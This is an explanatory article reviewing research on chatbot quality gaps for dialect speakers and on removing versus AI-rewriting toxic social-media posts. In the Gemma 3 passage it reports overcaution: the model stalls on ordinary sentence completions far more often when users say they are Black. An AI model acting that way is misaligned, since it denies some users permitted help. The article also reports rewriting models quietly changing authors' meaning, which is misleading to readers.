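Chatbots still serve speakers of some dialects worse than others, but recent studies don't show how much of the gap comes from efforts to reduce toxicity. Xu and colleagues could compare one model before and after detoxifying it, but outsiders usually see only the finished chatbot, and a gap there could also come from a shortage of dialect text in the training data.

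*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts in several dialects. Rufus gave more incorrect or unsure answers to prompts in minority dialects, and did worst when those prompts also contained typos. One feature that caused problems was the omission of "is" in AAE. Shopping questions are rarely toxic, so poor understanding of the dialect is a more likely cause than a safety filter.

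*Dialect vs Demographics* found a different pattern with Gemma 3, an open Google model. The researchers asked it to finish about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia. When the request began by saying that the user was a Black man, Gemma neither completed the sentence nor openly refused in 630 cases, for example asking for the full prompt instead. When the request was in AAE and didn't mention race, this happened 116 times, close to the 95 for a plain request in standard English. Alibaba's Qwen 3 had no refusals in any version.

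The large number for Gemma probably overstates its caution. There were only 38 open refusals on safety grounds across all six versions of the request, and a model may ask for the full prompt only because the sentence it was given is unfinished. The AAE instruction, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", was also an imitation, so real speakers might get different results.

The content of the answers changed too. When the models were asked to complete a sentence about Jesse Jackson Jr., a former member of the US Congress, they wrote vaguely of "legal trouble" if the user identified as Black. If the request was in AAE, they wrote that Jackson had been convicted of corruption and had served time in prison. The study classes such answers as less "sanitized" and treats this as a safety risk, but the blunter answer was also more informative in this case.

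## Removing or rephrasing posts in public discussion

A site that deletes rude posts may also lose much of its discussion of subjects that make people angry. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) measured this loss for political posts on Twitter (now X) and tested whether rewriting the toxic posts would reduce it.

### Measuring what a discussion loses

The researchers chose American accounts by random ID number and drew 5 million political tweets at random from the roughly 400 million that these accounts had posted. They used Perspective to score each tweet's toxicity. A language model trained on tweets then converted each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Tweets with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. "The CEO resigned yesterday" would be near "The chief executive stepped down last night", and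 both would be far from a sentence on an unrelated subject.

All the tweets together form a cloud of points. Removing some of them can move the cloud's centre or change how widely the points spread. The Bhattacharyya distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, combines both changes:

$$D = \frac{1}{8}(\mu_1-\mu_2)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2) + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_1\det\Sigma_2}}.$$

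Here $\mu_1$ is the centre of the cloud before removal and $\Sigma_1$ describes its spread in every direction. $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the same quantities after removal, and $\Sigma$ is the average of $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$. The first term measures how far the centre moved, and the second measures how much the spread changed.

Suppose a one-dimensional map has four posts, at −3, −1, 1 and 3. If a site removes the two outer posts, the centre stays at 0, so the first term is 0. The variance falls from 5 to 1, so the second term is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(3/\sqrt{5})$, or about 0.15. The distance would be 0 if neither the centre nor the spread had changed.

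Habibi and colleagues simulated a site that removes every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.8. This removed 3% of the tweets and clearly shifted the cloud of tweet embeddings, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect. The shift was about a fifth as large as the biggest one they could produce by removing that many tweets.

To gauge the size of the shift, the researchers used a program to sort the tweets into 67 topics, then deleted one to five topics at random, with 25 draws for each number. Deleting four topics shifted the cloud about as much, on average, as removing the toxic tweets. Four topics contained 6% of the tweets, so removing toxic tweets had about twice the effect per tweet.

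The two kinds of removal cause shifts of similar size but otherwise differ. Removing the toxic tweets did not eliminate any topic, but it shrank some much more than others. Insults aimed at politicians shrank the most, and discussion of racism, Donald Trump and the Black Lives Matter movement also shrank substantially.

About 96% of the shift came from a narrower spread and 4% from movement of the centre, so the toxic tweets tended to be far from the average tweet. Habibi and colleagues consider removing them a loss for the plurality of debate, because they express positions that few other people express. But a tweet can also be far from the average because it is an unusual string of insults.

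The pattern held with other embedding models, with two other toxicity detectors, and with German and Italian tweets. Twitter had already moderated the tweets in the sample, so the results describe the effect of filtering more strictly than Twitter did.

### Whether only rude words are lost

The shift would matter little if the removed tweets contained only abuse. To test this, Habibi and colleagues removed toxicity from the map itself and repeated the experiment.

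They had GPT-4o mini rewrite toxic tweets politely, and compared the embedding of each original with that of its rewrite. The differences show which directions on the map correspond to toxicity. They found the ten main directions and took them out of every tweet's embedding. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, the new position of a tweet at $x$ is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u.$$

On a map where a tweet's subject determines how far east it is and its rudeness how far north, this would move every tweet onto one east–west line. A rude tweet and a polite one about the same subject would end up in the same place. If toxic tweets differed from the rest only in rudeness, removing them would no longer shift the overall distribution of tweets on the map.

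After the projection, removing the toxic tweets still caused a substantial shift, though a somewhat smaller one than before. Habibi and colleagues also replaced all the toxic tweets with polite rewrites and then removed the rewrites. This caused an almost identical shift, which suggests that the projection had removed about as much toxicity as the rewriting had.

Both tests rely on GPT-4o mini to separate toxicity from content. If the model deletes the swearing from a tweet but leaves a hateful claim, the claim counts as content, and removing it adds to the measured loss. The tests are good evidence that removal eliminates more than rude wording, but some of the additional loss may be material a moderator wanted to remove.

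Rewriting the tweets that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, about one in ten, reduced their average score from 0.71 to 0.26. Replacing toxic tweets with rewrites shifted the cloud less than deleting them did. Habibi and colleagues show this difference in a graph but give no overall percentage. The difference was smallest for the most toxic tweets, because many of them contained only insults and had nothing worth keeping in a rewrite. Rewriting also helped less on topics where abuse made up a large share of the tweets.

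A smaller shift doesn't prove that a rewrite kept what the writer said. The rewrites had an average similarity of 0.97 to the originals, but this measure often misses changes in meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a tweet accuses the Prophet Muhammad of several crimes. The rewrite says only that people have described him in "various ways, including controversial ones". It keeps the subject, and probably much of the tweet's position on the map, but drops the accusation.

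### What the distance leaves out

The calculation treats all content as equally worth keeping. Losing a thousand first-hand accounts of police violence could shift the cloud as much as losing a thousand neo-Nazi slogans. Habibi and colleagues see this neutrality as an advantage because researchers don't have to decide which opinions deserve protection. The distance doesn't help moderators, who must make that decision.

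The simulation also assumes that everyone else would keep writing as before. If abuse had been driving people away, removing it might gain a site posts from people who would otherwise have left, and its discussions could become more varied.

Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, tested whether people behave differently when a site hides abuse. They ran two randomised trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a network where neighbours talk under their real names. In the first, Nextdoor could hide an offensive comment only after somebody had reported it, which reduced views of such comments by 12%. In the second, Perspective scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and Nextdoor hid from half the participants any that scored 0.7 or more. Those participants saw 95% fewer offensive posts. But over 60 days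 they didn't visit, read or write significantly more than the others, and they wrote just as many offensive posts.

These trials are strong evidence against a large effect on Nextdoor, where offensive posts were already very rare. Offensive posts made up about one in 1,700 of the posts that the second trial's control group viewed, whereas about one in 20 of the political tweets that Habibi and colleagues studied scored above the same threshold. Removing abuse could matter much more on a site where people see it every day. An average over so many users could also hide an effect on the few people the abuse targeted, and the trials didn't measure how anyone felt.

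### When the platform rewrites

A platform can rewrite posts without waiting for the writer or the reader to act. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) announced such a system for text chat in its games. Roblox used to replace forbidden words with hash signs, which could hide a useful warning from a teammate. Its software now rephrases profanity, so "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!" Everyone in the chat is notified that the text has changed, and the original still counts as a violation.

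The sender doesn't approve the new wording before other people read it. This matters little for a message like "Hurry up!", but a rewritten comment on a news site could put a false statement under the sender's name. Suppose a resident complained that the water office "still haven't answered my letter", and a program changed this to "refused to answer my letter". The resident would appear to accuse the office of something they never alleged. Ziegenbein and colleagues, who trained a model to rewrite inappropriate arguments, warn that adding or deleting information without permission makes it unclear whether the author or the platform is responsible for the result.

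There is little evidence about the effect on users. Roblox reports that an earlier experiment with warnings and time-outs saw 5% fewer filtered messages and 6% fewer penalties following abuse reports, but it gives no comparable results for rephrasing.

The risk is greater if readers can't tell that a post has changed. Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026), in *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, propose a system that would show users only the softened version of a harmful comment. When they rewrote two collections of toxic and hateful comments in four styles, the emotion that a classifier detected changed in 57% to 76% of cases. The classifier labelled many angry comments as happy after they were rewritten. They didn't test the system on readers.

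A platform that used one model for everybody's posts could also influence the debate as a whole. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines this danger with models that turn arguments into posts or polish existing ones, under instructions to keep each user's voice and meaning. A slight bias might go unnoticed in one rewrite, but across millions of posts it could make an opinion look more or less popular than it is.

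### When the author decides before posting

Asking the author to reconsider avoids most of the consent problem and has the best evidence from real use. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week randomised trial with 219,052 Twitter users. When a user in the treatment group was about to send a reply that a detector rated offensive, Twitter showed them the reply again and asked whether they wanted to send, edit or delete it, without suggesting new wording.

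The table shows what happened to a typical 1,000 of these replies. The split between kinds of edit comes from 100 edited replies that the researchers examined.

| Outcome | Replies |
|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 690 |
| Deleted before sending | 90 |
| Edited to be less offensive | 81 |
| Edited but equally offensive | 132 |
| Edited to be more offensive | 7 |

Many of the edits that made no difference only put asterisks in a swear word, and others changed nothing of substance.

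Users who could receive prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies overall than the control group. Their total number of replies didn't fall significantly, so the prompts don't seem to have discouraged replies in general. The effect was probably limited because few offensive replies led to a prompt. Control users sent an average of 6.2 offensive replies each, but only about 2.1 of these met all the conditions for a prompt, partly because Twitter showed nobody more than two prompts a day.

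The prompts also seem to have affected what people wrote later. About 13% fewer users in the treatment group than in the control group went on to write five or more replies that qualified for a prompt. Replies to prompted users were slightly less offensive too. But the more often users saw the prompt, the more likely they were to send a reply unchanged, so a site might have to vary it. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

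A tool can also suggest a rewrite. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to build one, *DeMod*, for the Chinese social network Weibo. It highlights the toxic words in a draft, explains the problem and can simulate how a friend or a parent might respond. It then offers a new version in the user's style, which it learns from their earlier posts. The user decides whether to post it.

In an automatic test, DeMod rewrote 3,211 toxic posts, and 170 were still toxic afterwards. Many of the failures involved prejudice about gender or region. For example, one post said that Shanghai always discriminates against outsiders, and DeMod's version said that it "has some biases" against them.

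Thirty-five Weibo users then tried DeMod for a week. More than 65% rated its rewrites highly for keeping the meaning, but seven of the 35 were unwilling to accept them. Some complained that DeMod had turned criticism into a neutral or even positive remark. Asked which functions they preferred, 26 chose detection and 17 chose rewriting. Many people may therefore prefer knowing what is wrong with a draft to having a program fix it. The participants had volunteered to use such a tool, so people in the middle of an argument might be less receptive.

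An author who is offered a rewrite may not be entirely free to refuse it. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a system that lets software developers choose between their original comment and several polite versions. If the author keeps an offensive original, the system alerts the moderators, and the comment may not appear on the site. The paper presents the choice as a protection for free speech, but an author who expects the comment to be blocked has a strong reason to accept a rewrite they dislike.

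*Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which an AI suggested how participants could make a political comment humbler. Participants were free to post the original, the suggestion or their own variation on it.

### When the reader's software rewrites

The person who wanted 4chan's news about the epidemic without its slurs could have used a program on their own computer to filter or rewrite the posts, leaving the forum unchanged for everyone else. The reader would have agreed to the change, and no new words would have appeared in public under an author's name.

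Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, built DIY-MOD, a browser extension for Reddit. Users describe in their own words what they want to avoid. The extension can then blur or rewrite text and alter pictures, and it labels every post it changes. If unwanted material takes up most of a post, the extension covers the post with a warning that the user can click through.

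Rashed and Jahanbakhsh first interviewed 12 people with phobias, trauma or other sensitivities that general rules do not cover. One participant had found friends' pregnancy announcements painful after a miscarriage. A platform could not reasonably remove such posts for everyone, but a reader's own filter can remove them for that reader. Another participant wanted protection but said, "I don't want to take away somebody else's ability to talk". In two user studies, the researchers found that DIY-MOD made people feel safer and more in control, and let them read material they would otherwise have avoided.

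The software has to process posts before the reader sees them. DIY-MOD took about 5 to 15 seconds to prepare the first 25 posts, though it usually had later ones ready in time. Many people may also give up on such tools. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) studied a browser extension that changed people's social media feeds; 17,095 people installed it, but 9,386 kept it for at least a week. That extension didn't rewrite toxic posts, and some people may have stopped using it for reasons that wouldn't apply to an extension they had chosen themselves.

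Softer wording may also protect readers less than they expect. In *HateBuffer* (2025), 80 people acted as moderators for a fictional news site, some of them with software that softened the hate speech they had to judge. Those who used it found the comments less severe and described the software in interviews as a useful buffer, but their mood and fatigue were no better than the control group's. They knew they were reading hate speech, which may have been upsetting however it was worded.

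Private rewriting can cause misunderstandings as well. A reader who sees a mild version of an insult might send a friendly answer that the other person takes as sarcasm. More seriously, the software could hide a threat from the person who most needs to know about it. If somebody spreads abuse about a woman in her town, software on her computer does not change what her neighbours read.

### When to remove a post

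Rewriting makes some posts worse. Suppose somebody writes, "I know which bus the billing clerk takes home, and I'll be waiting." A program might turn this into "I would like to speak to the billing clerk in person," which hides the danger from the clerk and from anyone who might have called the police. The site should take the threat down, keep an exact copy and make sure that somebody can act on it. Habibi and colleagues favour rewriting in many cases, but they also say that direct threats and defamation may not be worth keeping in any form.

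Rewriting also works poorly for abuse that targets one person. If 200 strangers tell a woman that she is stupid and ugly, a program could turn their messages into polite criticisms of her intelligence and appearance. She would still have 200 unwanted messages, and she would find it harder to show that she was being harassed.

*Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) found that content creators felt emotionally safer deleting hateful comments than replying to or ignoring them. Deleting comments can provoke retaliation, so the paper suggests that platforms let creators combine deletion with other protections, such as restrictions on repeat offenders.

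Removing a post may also change how its author behaves, if the author knows about the removal. Grüning and Katsaros describe an earlier study in which Facebook users became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed theirs and notified them. Hiding comments without telling their authors had no significant effect. A platform that rewrites posts without telling their authors would give them equally little reason to change.

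The most difficult posts make a hateful claim in abusive language. One tweet in the study by Habibi and colleagues sarcastically thanked the Auschwitz museum for its "hospitality" towards Jews, and added an obscenity about them and a hashtag praising Hitler. GPT-4o mini replaced the obscenity with "I have strong feelings about this topic" and kept the rest, including the hashtag. The rewrite is less obscene but still mocks the victims of the Holocaust.

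*HateBuffer* gives some support to the worry that softer wording makes hatred more acceptable, since its participants judged the softened comments less severe. But they also recognised hate speech slightly more often than the control group did, and felt the software helped keep them from getting used to biased opinions. However, these participants were looking for hate speech, and an ordinary reader might mistake a politely worded version for a reasonable opinion.

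A site can't use a toxicity score to identify these posts once they are polite, so to remove them it needs a rule about what people may claim. Such a rule is more controversial than a ban on insults. Many sites would remove even a polite demand to take the vote away from an ethnic minority, but their users will disagree about harsh criticism of a religion or of immigration. The site also has to apply the rule before it rewrites anything, as Ke and colleagues' system does when it filters out comments with no acceptable civil version.

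Without that check, rewriting could help hateful claims spread. Habibi and colleagues also used data on earlier tweets to predict how many likes and retweets the rewrites would get, and they predicted slightly more than the originals had received. Wider reach would be welcome for a complaint about a government, but for the tweet about Auschwitz it would mean the site had helped spread a Holocaust joke.
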